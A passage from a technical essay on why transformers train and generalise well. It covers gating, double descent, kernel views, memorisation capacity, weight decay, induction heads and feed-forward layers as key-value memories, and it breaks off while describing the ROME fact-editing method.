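3. The entries of $p_k$ are random with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Averaged over many units, the extra factor is $x_i\cdot x_j/d$.
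4. The derivatives with respect to $w_k$ gain the same factor. Those with respect to $p_k$ add a term that is negligible in a very wide layer.

The matrix for the gated network is therefore

$$\tilde K_{ij} \approx K_{ij}\,\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{d}.$$

Lyu and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent Gaussian vectors. The extra factor is then close to 1 when $i = j$ and close to 0 for two different examples, with a typical size of 0.1 if $d = 100$. Gating therefore leaves the diagonal of the matrix almost unchanged and shrinks the other entries, so the examples interfere less with each other.

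With more examples than inputs, the gate lowers the condition number by a factor of order $d$. For 2,000 examples with 100 inputs each, their formulas for very wide networks give a condition number of about 3,500 for the plain network and 43 for the gated one. The bound they cite implies that halving the loss takes at most about 2,400 steps without the gate and 30 with it.

The theory also predicts when the gated network should have the lower loss. Errors shrink faster in directions where the matrix has a larger eigenvalue. The plain network's largest eigenvalue is greater than the gated network's, so at the same learning rate its loss should fall faster at first. The gated network should overtake it later because its smallest eigenvalue is larger than the plain network's. The loss curves crossed in this way on Gaussian data and on images of handwritten digits, and with several activation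 functions. A higher learning rate reduced the plain network's early lead, as the theory implies.

Lyu and colleagues found lower condition numbers when they put gated layers into two larger models, a vision transformer and GPT-2. They also plotted the generalisation gap against the training loss for these models and for an image network without attention. At the same training loss, gated and plain networks had nearly the same gap, and the difference was not statistically significant. Changing the optimiser affected the gap much more than gating did.

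The theory leaves out most of a real transformer. It covers one hidden layer with Gaussian inputs, while token vectors are correlated and change as earlier layers learn. Real networks also learn new features, which a network with a fixed $K$ can't do. The two networks in the theory have the same width, so the gated one has more parameters, although Lyu and colleagues point out that the width cancels out of the condition number. The theorem in the main text gives both condition numbers as a factor of $d$ smaller than the appendix does, but their ratio is the same in both versions.

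Another problem is that multiplication may not cause the improvement. ReLU never gives a negative output, so the gradients for two perpendicular inputs still have a cosine similarity of about 0.32. The gradients for all examples therefore share a direction, which produces one very large eigenvalue. The gate removes this shared direction because $p_k\cdot x$ is negative as often as it is positive. In the same idealised setting, an ungated $\tanh$ layer does not have this shared direction either, because its outputs are also negative half the time. If conditioning were all that mattered, changing the activation function could bring much of the same benefit.

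### Does gating improve expressive power or training?

The measurements of Lyu and colleagues make it unlikely that gating works mainly by improving generalisation. They don't decide between expressive power and trainability.

If gating only speeds up training, plain layers should eventually catch up. Shazeer's results don't show whether they would. SwiGLU's lead over ReLU was 0.053 after 65,536 steps and 0.041 after eight times as many, so it shrank by about a quarter. The lead might vanish with much longer training or settle at a lower value.

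Zhang's products also give mixed evidence. For a product of $k$ projections, the reasoning of Lyu and colleagues gives a matrix with entries proportional to $(x_i\cdot x_j/d)^k$. Each extra factor shrinks the off-diagonal entries further, so four factors should train faster than three, but three did better. However, the four-factor layer was narrower, to keep the number of parameters equal, and training with several factors can be unstable in ways that the idealised theory leaves out.

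Three experiments would help to settle the matter:

- One could train plain and gated layers with an optimiser that corrects poor conditioning. If the gated layers' lead disappeared, conditioning would be the better explanation.
- One could train a plain layer to reproduce the outputs of a trained gated layer with the same number of parameters. If even long training with several optimisers left a large error, that would point to expressive power.
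- One could measure how the error falls as the networks grow, after training each to its lowest loss. Queiruga's theory predicts a steeper fall for gated layers, while an advantage in speed alone should leave no difference at that point.

Both explanations may be partly right. The products that save parameters also change the gradients, so an experiment that only switches the gate on and off can't separate the two effects.

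### Gates on attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added gates to attention, which already contains products. If $Y$ is the quantity to be gated and $X$ the matrix of normalised token vectors, their gate computes

$$Y' = Y \odot \text{sigmoid}(XW_\theta),$$

where $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix. They tried five positions in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens:

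| What the gate scales | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| nothing | 6.026 |
| queries | 5.981 |
| keys | 6.016 |
| values | 5.820 |
| each head's weighted average | 5.761 |
| attention output after $W_O$ | 6.017 |

The best gate adds 201 million parameters. Adding as many through extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A much smaller gate, with one number for each head and 1.6 million parameters in total, reached 5.792, so the number of added parameters doesn't explain the gain.

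Qiu and colleagues then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, narrowing the feed-forward layers to offset the parameters added by the gate. The gate lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130, or 0.8 per cent. It raised accuracy from 59.1 to 59.6 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 69.1 to 70.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These gains are modest, but the gate also made training more stable. A deeper model trained on 1 trillion tokens diverged at a high learning rate without the gate, while the gated version reached its best perplexity at that rate.

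They give two reasons for the improvement. One is nonlinearity. Within a head, $W_V$ and $W_O$ act as a single low-rank matrix, and a gate between them makes this step nonlinear. This would explain why gating the values or the weighted average helps, and why a gate after $W_O$ does almost nothing.

Some of their other results fit this explanation less well:

- Applying an activation function between the two matrices, without a gate, lowered perplexity only from 6.026 to 5.975.
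- Adding a linear function of the token's own vector at the same point lowered it to 5.882, although that step introduces no nonlinearity.
- Normalising each head's output lowered it to 5.847, about two-thirds of the full gain, with almost no extra parameters. Saratchandran's preconditioned attention makes essentially the same change and justifies it by conditioning.

It is also unclear whether multiplying is better than adding. Adding a function of the token's vector to a head's output gave 5.821, worse than the 5.761 from multiplying. But the added function used Swish, while the multiplying gate used the sigmoid. A multiplying gate with Swish gave 5.822, practically the same as adding. The advantage may therefore come from the sigmoid rather than from multiplication in general.

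The other reason they give is sparsity. The best gate had an average value of only 0.12, so it usually suppressed most of a head's output. Restricting it to values between 0.5 and 1 raised perplexity to 5.900, and a gate that was the same for every input gave 5.917. It seems to help when the gate can suppress what a head has gathered for a particular token. The gated model also relied less on attention sinks, and the share of attention on the first token fell from 47 to 5 per cent. When Qiu and colleagues extended the 1.7-billion-parameter models to texts of 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 on a long-context test and the ordinary one 31.7. They offer no rigorous explanation for that difference.

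### Relations that no entry stores

Products also matter for the lookup-table view, because a product can compute a relation between two vectors even when the model has no entry for either. Suppose $W_QW_K^{\top}$ leaves some set of directions unchanged. The attention score then includes the dot product of the two tokens' vectors in those directions, which is high when the vectors match there. This also works for new vectors, whereas a table of matching values would need another entry for each one.

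The concordance heads may work partly this way. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of $W_QW_K^{\top}$ were mostly positive in these heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. With positive eigenvalues, a feature tends to score highly against itself, so the head can detect a match without a separate rule for each feature. The model also uses the same heads for fruit colours and for sums, which suggests that they make a general comparison.

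The model must still have learned that bananas are yellow. An earlier layer may have added that fact to the banana token's vector, or the product matrix may link the two features, which would make the matrix a kind of table. Kamath and colleagues do not settle what information the heads use or which properties they can check. A better test would define new properties in the prompt, such as the colour of an invented fruit, because the model could not have stored those pairs during training.

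## Do overparameterisation and regularisation explain why transformers generalise?

At the same training loss, gated and plain layers had nearly the same generalisation gap, so something other than gating must keep that gap small. The fifth account attributes the small gap to properties that transformers share with other large networks.

The puzzle of why neural networks generalise became famous in 2016, when Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on images with random labels. The networks fitted these labels, which they could do only by memorising them. Yet the same kind of network classified new images well after training with the correct labels. Memorising the correct labels and learning the general pattern both give a low training loss, so the loss alone can't explain why networks learn the general pattern.

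### Double descent

In the classical picture, the error on new data is a U-shaped function of the number of parameters. Small models miss real patterns and large ones fit the noise. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how the curve can continue once a model fits its training data perfectly:

| Number of parameters | Error on training data | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
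| very few | high | high |
| a moderate number | lower | lowest point of the U |
| just enough for a perfect fit | about zero | peak |
| many more | about zero | falls again |

Belkin and colleagues named this curve double descent in 2019. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it to 1989 work by Opper and colleagues and reproduces it with a linear model.

A small linear model shows why extra parameters can help. Suppose it must fit one noisy measurement, $y = 1$, exactly. If the input has a single feature with a value of 0.1, the weight must be 10, and the prediction for a new input with a feature of 1 is 10. Now add a second feature with a value of 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit the measurement, and the pair with the smallest norm is about $(0.099,\, 0.990)$, so the first weight is about 100 times smaller than before. Gradient descent from zero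 finds this pair without any penalty on large weights, because every step adds a multiple of the input vector $(0.1,\, 1)$. This is implicit regularisation, a bias towards certain solutions that comes from the training method or the model's design.

The peak also appears when researchers vary the training time or the amount of data. According to *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), noisy labels make it higher and regularisation makes it lower. But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. The paper suggests that common practices such as early stopping suppress it.

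### Very wide networks as kernel machines

The neural tangent kernel, which Lyu and colleagues used to study gating, also shows how a network with unlimited parameters can generalise. Jacot and colleagues introduced it in 2018. In the limit of infinite width, where each weight barely moves, the output is a linear function of the changes in the weights:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \nabla f_0(x)\cdot(w - w_0),$$

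where $f_0$ is the untrained network and $w_0$ its weights. Gradient descent moves the weights only along the gradients of the training examples $x_i$, so the trained network has the form

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i c_i\,K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f_0(x)\cdot\nabla f_0(x').$$

This is a kernel machine over the training examples. Its fixed kernel determines which functions the network learns easily, however many parameters there are.

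Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, extends the idea to networks of any width, whose gradients change during training. With very small steps and training examples $x_i$ whose outputs are $y_i$, the output at a new input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,\nabla y(x)\cdot\nabla y(x_i).$$

Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

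$$y = b + \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x,x') = \int \nabla y(x)\cdot\nabla y(x')\,dt,$$

where $b$ is the untrained network's output and $a_i$ is a weighted average of $-\partial L/\partial y_i$. Domingos calls this $K$ the path kernel. He concludes that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples, and doubts that deep learning works by discovering new representations. If he is right, a transformer is much closer to a lookup table over its training text than it seems.

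The theorem is sound, but it doesn't support that strong a conclusion. Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients $a_i$ depend on the new input, whereas those of an ordinary kernel machine do not. The path kernel also contains the network's gradients at every stage of training, so it reflects any features the network has learned by then. Computing the kernel therefore requires training the network first. The formula shows how much each training example contributes to a prediction, but it doesn't explain why the prediction is good. Later work has refined the mathematics without solving this problem. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) replaces the infinitely small training steps with finite ones, and *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) allows the learning rate to vary.

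The neural tangent kernel limit, however, does exclude learned features, at least in the usual sense. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) shows that training doesn't change the similarities between hidden-layer vectors in this limit, so pretraining such a network prepares it for a new task no better than random initialisation does. Language models depend on pretraining, so this limit leaves out something essential about them.

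It is less clear how much the lack of feature learning hurts. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) found that fully connected networks generally did better with a nearly fixed kernel, while convolutional networks did better when they learned features. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (Sernau, 2024) argues that an infinitely wide network can select useful features from its infinite supply of fixed ones. In Sernau's experiments, kernel versions did worse than ordinary networks even when the ordinary ones could not learn features, and a version of the limit based on an Adam-like optimiser closed the gap. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) adds that, under a different definition, features do evolve in the limit. But simplified attention doesn't reach the kernel regime at practical widths, so none of these results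 directly describes real transformers.

### How many training tokens does each parameter have?

Explanations based on overparameterisation apply only to models that could fit their training data exactly. A first check is to divide the number of training tokens by the number of parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 840 tokens per parameter.

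*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two points of comparison. Chinchilla, whose developers at DeepMind worked out how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation, had 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B had about 1,900, because developers often train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run. The ratio is lower in very large mixture-of-experts models, such as those that *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and DeepSeek (2026) describe:

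| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 10 trillion | 1,700 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 5.9 trillion | 840 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 170 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 45 trillion | 60 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 43 |

DeepSeek's total includes 196 billion parameters in a separate memory module. The ratios alone don't show whether these models could memorise their data, because one parameter might store information about many tokens.

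### How much can a transformer memorise?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity with random data, which contain no patterns to learn. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Every token then carries 11 bits of information, and every sequence 704.
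2. Train a small GPT-style model on the sequences for a million steps.
3. Add up $-\log_2 p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. This is the number of bits needed to record the data with the model's help.
4. Subtract the result from the total information in the data. The difference is what the model has memorised.
5. Repeat with more sequences until the difference stops growing.

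The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equal to 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

Other estimates are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a study that found 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to tiny transformers with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Since most text appears far fewer than 100 times in a language model's training, 3.6 bits is a high estimate.

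Even at that figure, Olmo 3 7B could store only about 25 billion bits, or 0.004 bits per training token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could store 0.06 bits per token, if its parameters hold as much as those of the small models. If each token needed one bit, a model would be full at 3.6 tokens per parameter. Large language models are therefore not overparameterised relative to their training text, and they can't have memorised most of it word for word. They may still reproduce passages that occurred many times, and they may store a lot of information, such as facts, in compressed form.

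Vision transformers, by contrast, can have far more capacity than they need to memorise their training labels. ViT-Base has 86 million parameters and is often trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images. Each label carries about 10 bits, so at 3.6 bits per parameter the model could store all the labels in about 4 per cent of its capacity. Why it doesn't simply memorise them therefore needs explaining.

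### What happened when the data outgrew the model

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated web text. The loss on new text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the data exceeded it, which is double descent with the amount of data on the horizontal axis. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads to general patterns. More data would improve predictions anyway, so the evidence for this explanation is that the loss started to fall at the point predicted from the measured capacity.

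They also gave models the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checked whether the models could complete it. Models trained on very small datasets always could. For models trained on large datasets, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for passages they had never seen. A correct completion from these models was not evidence of memorisation, because they could often predict such text without having stored it.

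Guessing from the loss whether a passage was in the training data also became harder as the data grew. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula to this trend in small models and used it to predict how well such guesses would score on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A score of 0.5 is chance. For three sizes of training set, they predicted 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and measured 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, the formula gives a score of 0.5.

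### Training on too little text

Language models become overparameterised when text is scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied this case because the computation used for pretraining grows much faster than the supply of web text. They trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, or up to seven parameters per token, repeating the text several times.

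With the standard settings, the models overfitted after too many passes through the text. Their loss on new text began to rise, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. Increasing model size alone did not produce a second descent in this range.

Stronger weight decay solved the problem. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by the learning rate times a chosen constant. Most developers set the constant to 0.1. Kim and colleagues tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of passes, and found these best values:

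| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes | Weight decay | Shrinkage per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.24% |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.48% |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.32% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.32% |

The last column gives the shrinkage per step, which is the weight decay multiplied by the run's highest learning rate. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. But the shrinkage per step doesn't rise steadily with model size, so these results don't show that larger models need ever more regularisation.

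With these settings, the loss fell with every increase in size, close to the curve

$$\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula, the loss falls from about 3.78 at 150 million parameters to 3.47 at 1.4 billion, and approaches 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

Averaging the predictions of several models worked better still. Three models with 300 million parameters each, averaged together, had a loss below 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size. The best ensembles had members trained with less weight decay and more passes over the data, so each member overfitted more. Averaging can therefore partly replace regularisation, probably because separately trained models overfit in different ways. Kim and colleagues mention that averaging may also help because each model learns different useful features.

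The exact limits depend on the rest of the training method. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that batch size also matters, and that sharing one matrix between the input and output embeddings and applying weight decay to it improves results substantially. Still, the experiments support one half of the fifth account, since regularisation clearly helped overparameterised transformers generalise. They are also evidence against the idea that size and the transformer design provide enough regularisation by themselves.

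### A preference for insensitive functions

Transformers are somewhat biased towards simple functions even without regularisation. Researchers study this bias with functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit. A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone. Parity, which reports whether the number of ones is odd, has a sensitivity of 20 at every string of 20 bits. A majority vote over 21 bits has a sensitivity of zero at about two-thirds of all strings, where no single vote would change the result. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) treats low sensitivity as the equivalent of smoothness for such functions, and its experiments suggest that transformers are biased towards it.

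Averaging probably helps transformers generalise. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 tokens, changing one token's value moves the average by only a thousandth of that change. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that, as a result, a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must sit in a very steep minimum of the loss, where small changes to the parameters ruin the fit. Gradient descent is unlikely to find such a minimum.

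*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related result for transformers with random weights. For long enough inputs, they have zero probability of computing any function whose output, for every input string, can be changed by flipping a single bit. Parity is such a function, but so is the very simple function that copies the first bit. The theory implies that transformers should be unable to learn to copy the first bit, but they did learn it at practical input lengths, so a preference at the start of training is an imperfect guide to what the trained model will compute.

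The preference for insensitive functions can also keep transformers from learning the correct one. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained transformers on inputs with randomly flipped bits, paired with the correct outputs for the original inputs. The function that best predicts outputs from noisy bits is often less sensitive than the true function, and the transformers generally failed to learn the true one. LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, also failed, but by overfitting. This difference suggests that part of the preference is specific to transformers.

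### Weight decay and the rank of attention

Weight decay penalises an attention head's query and key matrices separately, which favours a low-rank product $W_QW_K^{\top}$. Suppose this product stretches one direction by $\sigma$. The split with the smallest weights gives each matrix a factor of $\sqrt{\sigma}$, so the squared factors add up to $2\sigma$. A penalty on the squared weights therefore pulls $\sigma$ down with constant force, even when $\sigma$ is already small, and can remove the direction altogether. A penalty on the product itself would be $\sigma^2$, and its pull would fade as $\sigma$ approached zero.

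Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, observed that weight decay markedly reduced the rank of both the query–key and the value–output products, even when no training data was repeated. They found that this lower rank sometimes made language models worse, and saw advantages in setting the weight decay for attention separately.

At ordinary strengths, weight decay may have only a slight effect on rank. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the usual value of 0.1 left the matrices close to full rank, while a value of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product. Low rank therefore can't explain much about models trained with the usual setting. It could partly explain why strong weight decay stopped the overfitting in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where the best values were mostly above 1.0.

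### Is a preference for simple solutions enough?

Wilson argues that none of these phenomena calls for a new theory. His central idea is the soft inductive bias: instead of forbidding complicated functions, a model can allow them all and prefer the simple ones. His example is a polynomial with many terms and the loss

$$\text{error on the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. Higher powers cost more, so the polynomial fits a straight line to data on a straight line, although it has enough terms to fit pure noise. Like the networks in the experiment with random labels, it can memorise but doesn't when a simple pattern exists.

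An old theorem makes the idea precise. If the error for each example lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent training examples and $C$ is the length in bits of the shortest suitable description of the trained model. The number of parameters doesn't appear. With a million examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a model that compresses to 10,000 bits has an error on new data at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error. For a model that needs a million bits, the margin is 59 points, which is almost no guarantee. A model that has memorised random labels can't be compressed much, so the theorem rightly promises nothing for it. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10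 to 16.6 per cent.

The theorem guarantees that a compressible model with a low training error will generalise, but not that training will find one. Wilson suggests that good solutions take up far more of the parameter space than bad ones, and that this advantage grows with the number of parameters. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised competitively. He says it is "a fascinating open question" why larger models should compress better. Kim and colleagues saw overfitting at ordinary weight decay, so the tendency towards good solutions is not always strong enough to prevent it.

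His argument also limits what the fifth account can explain about transformers. Polynomials, random forests and other models also show double descent or can fit noise without harm, yet none of them can write a page of sensible text. Wilson thinks neural networks stand apart because they learn which inputs to treat as similar. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a trained network can give them similar vectors. Attention learns this kind of similarity between tokens.

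Transformers build in less structure than earlier designs and leave more to learning. Convolutional networks process every part of an image in the same way, so shifting an object shifts the response to it. Vision transformers do not have this property built in for whole images, but Wilson cites a study in which trained ones came closer to it than convolutional networks, which break it slightly when they sample the image.

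## Is a trained transformer a lookup table?

A language model can't hold most of its training text word for word, but it might still work mainly by storing entries and retrieving them. People who call a transformer a lookup table may mean any of three things:

- The whole model is a table that lists an output for every input.
- Attention looks things up in the current text, by matching queries to keys.
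- The feed-forward layers are a memory that training has filled with patterns and facts.

A simple counting argument shows that a trained transformer cannot be a literal lookup table. The claims about attention and feed-forward layers describe real parts of the model, but researchers disagree about how much those claims leave out.

### Why the model can't be a literal table

With 50,000 token types, there are $50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, at which a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than $4 \times 10^{12}$ bits. Even if a lookup table needed only one bit for each text's row, the model would have room for about one row in $10^{81}$.

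Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, but a table with rows only for the sensible ones would still be too large for the model to store. If each token has just ten plausible successors, there are $10^{20}$ sensible texts, about 28 million times as many as the model has bits. Real models also accept texts of many thousands of tokens, and they produce next-token probabilities even for gibberish. A model must therefore compute most of its outputs from something far smaller than a full table.

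That something could be a compressed table with a rule for filling the gaps. A printed table of logarithms gives 0.3692 for 2.34 and 0.3711 for 2.35. A reader who needs the logarithm of 2.345 can take the midpoint, 0.37015, which is close to the true value of 0.37014. With this rule, 900 rows are enough for any number between 1 and 10. The counting argument does not rule out a table of this kind.

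François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, defended a version of this view in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023). He compares a language model to a database but notes two differences. The model stores its data on a continuous surface, so a user can retrieve points between the stored ones, and it stores programs as well as facts. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite in the style of" are the key that locates a program, and the poem and "Shakespeare" are the program's inputs.

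On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet called language models a "big interpolative memory" and described ARC as a set of puzzles designed to resist memorisation. A forum post, *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, quotes him as saying that models can't adapt to novelty, at least until someone uses them in a search loop or something similar. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original puzzles, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Current models can write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which may fall under Chollet's exception. The score is therefore clearer evidence against a limit on the whole system than against his description of a single pass through the layers.

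The bigger difficulty is that a program still has to be run after it is looked up, just as someone who looks up the method of long division still has to do the division. So once the entries can be programs, the view no longer implies that little computation happens between storage and output.

### Attention as a soft dictionary

The words "key" and "value" come from databases and programming, where a dictionary is a set of key–value pairs. A query returns the value whose key matches it exactly, or nothing. Gradient descent can't train such a lookup directly, because a small change to the query either leaves the result unchanged or switches it abruptly to another entry.

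In 2015, Sukhbaatar and colleagues avoided this problem in their memory networks by comparing the query with every stored vector and returning a weighted average. A year later, Miller and colleagues used one vector for matching and another for the content to return, and called them keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues described attention in the same terms. An attention head comes close to an ordinary dictionary when its bandwidth is narrow.

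This dictionary contains only the current text, so even a head that retrieves an entry perfectly is not retrieving anything from the training data.

Induction heads are the best-studied case of near-exact retrieval. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how they complete a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a story introduces a character called Ada Quill, and the word "Ada" then comes up again. If each name is one token, the model can predict the surname as follows:

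1. In an early layer, one head attends from every token to the token before it. This adds a record to the vector for "Quill" that the previous token was "Ada".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Ada". The query matches the keys of tokens that follow an "Ada".
3. "Quill" has such a key, so it receives most of the weight.
4. The head's value and output matrices copy the identity of "Quill" to the second "Ada", which raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token.

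The key in the second step depends on the result of the first, so the method needs two layers. This is why induction heads appear in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

Olsson and colleagues define these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of real text doesn't help. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, whereas a table of pairs would need a separate entry for each one, such as "Ada Quill". They stress that the heads are "*not* memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics" (an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens).

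### How far does retrieval from the context go?

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they measured as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Their evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. Later experiments support a large role in some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose pattern they had to learn. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and one with 3 billion did only somewhat better. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

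Learning a task from examples seems to depend on something other than the copying that induction heads do. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested 12 models by giving them ten examples of a task and a new case whose answer was not in the prompt. If the task is to name opposites and the new word is "tall", an induction head has no earlier "short" to copy.

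Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task itself. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, inserted the average into a prompt with shuffled answers, and checked whether the correct answer became more likely. Removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Removing induction heads while keeping the main function vector heads reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. Many function vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, and they speculate that learning to copy helps a model learn the more abstract method.

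Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that some heads copy the next token, while others attend to the end of a word made of several tokens and copy its meaning. With 32 of the token-copying heads switched off, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. With the corresponding heads switched off, Llama 3 8B replaced a Python loop with a shorter expression that does the same thing. Switching off the meaning-copying heads damaged translation and the naming of synonyms but left the copying of nonsense intact. So even when a head copies, it can retrieve a concept that later layers still have to turn into words.

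### The feed-forward layer as a key–value memory

The idea that feed-forward layers store things goes back to a simple piece of algebra. Leaving out the constants, the original feed-forward layer is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\ x\cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

where $k_i$ is the $i$-th column of the first matrix and $v_i$ the $i$-th row of the second. Each hidden unit compares the token's vector with a key and adds its value in proportion to the match. This is the formula of a memory network, except that the weights don't have to add up to one. Unlike in attention, the keys and values are fixed after training.

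The algebra holds for any network with one hidden layer, so it can't show by itself that the units behave like memories. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 units in each layer. They chose ten units per layer at random and found the 25 beginnings of training sentences that best matched each unit's key. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these.

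The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 65 to 80 per cent of the sentence beginnings matched one of these patterns. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers they more often concerned meaning, such as text about television series.

To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, which turns it into a ranking of possible next tokens. They then checked whether the top token was the one that followed the key's best-matching text. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5 per cent of the units, which is low but thousands of times the rate for random guesses.

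These results fit the idea of a memory, but 25 examples from a training set of about 100 million tokens show only what activates a unit most strongly. On ordinary text, 10 to 50 per cent of a layer's units were active at once, or roughly 400 to 2,000 memories per token. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual unit.

Adding up the values can easily produce such a result. If one active unit gives "river" a score of 3 and "bank" a score of 2, and another gives "money" 3 and "bank" 2, their sum favours "bank", which neither unit ranked first. When a unit did agree with its layer, the predicted token was often a very common word such as "the", or the text was only a few tokens long. Geva and colleagues suggest that single units may hold ready-made answers for very common patterns. In other cases, the output combines hundreds of entries,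 and there are vastly more possible combinations than entries.

The gated layers in current models are even less like an ordinary memory, because a unit can have a negative coefficient and so subtract its value from the residual stream.

### Editing a fact

If a feed-forward layer stores facts, it should be possible to change one fact and leave the others alone. In 2022 Meng and colleagues did this with a method called ROME. They started by looking for the place where a fact matters:

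1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and record all its internal vectors.
2. Run it again with noise added to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes unlikely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded vectors.
4. Note which restored vectors make "Paris" likely again.

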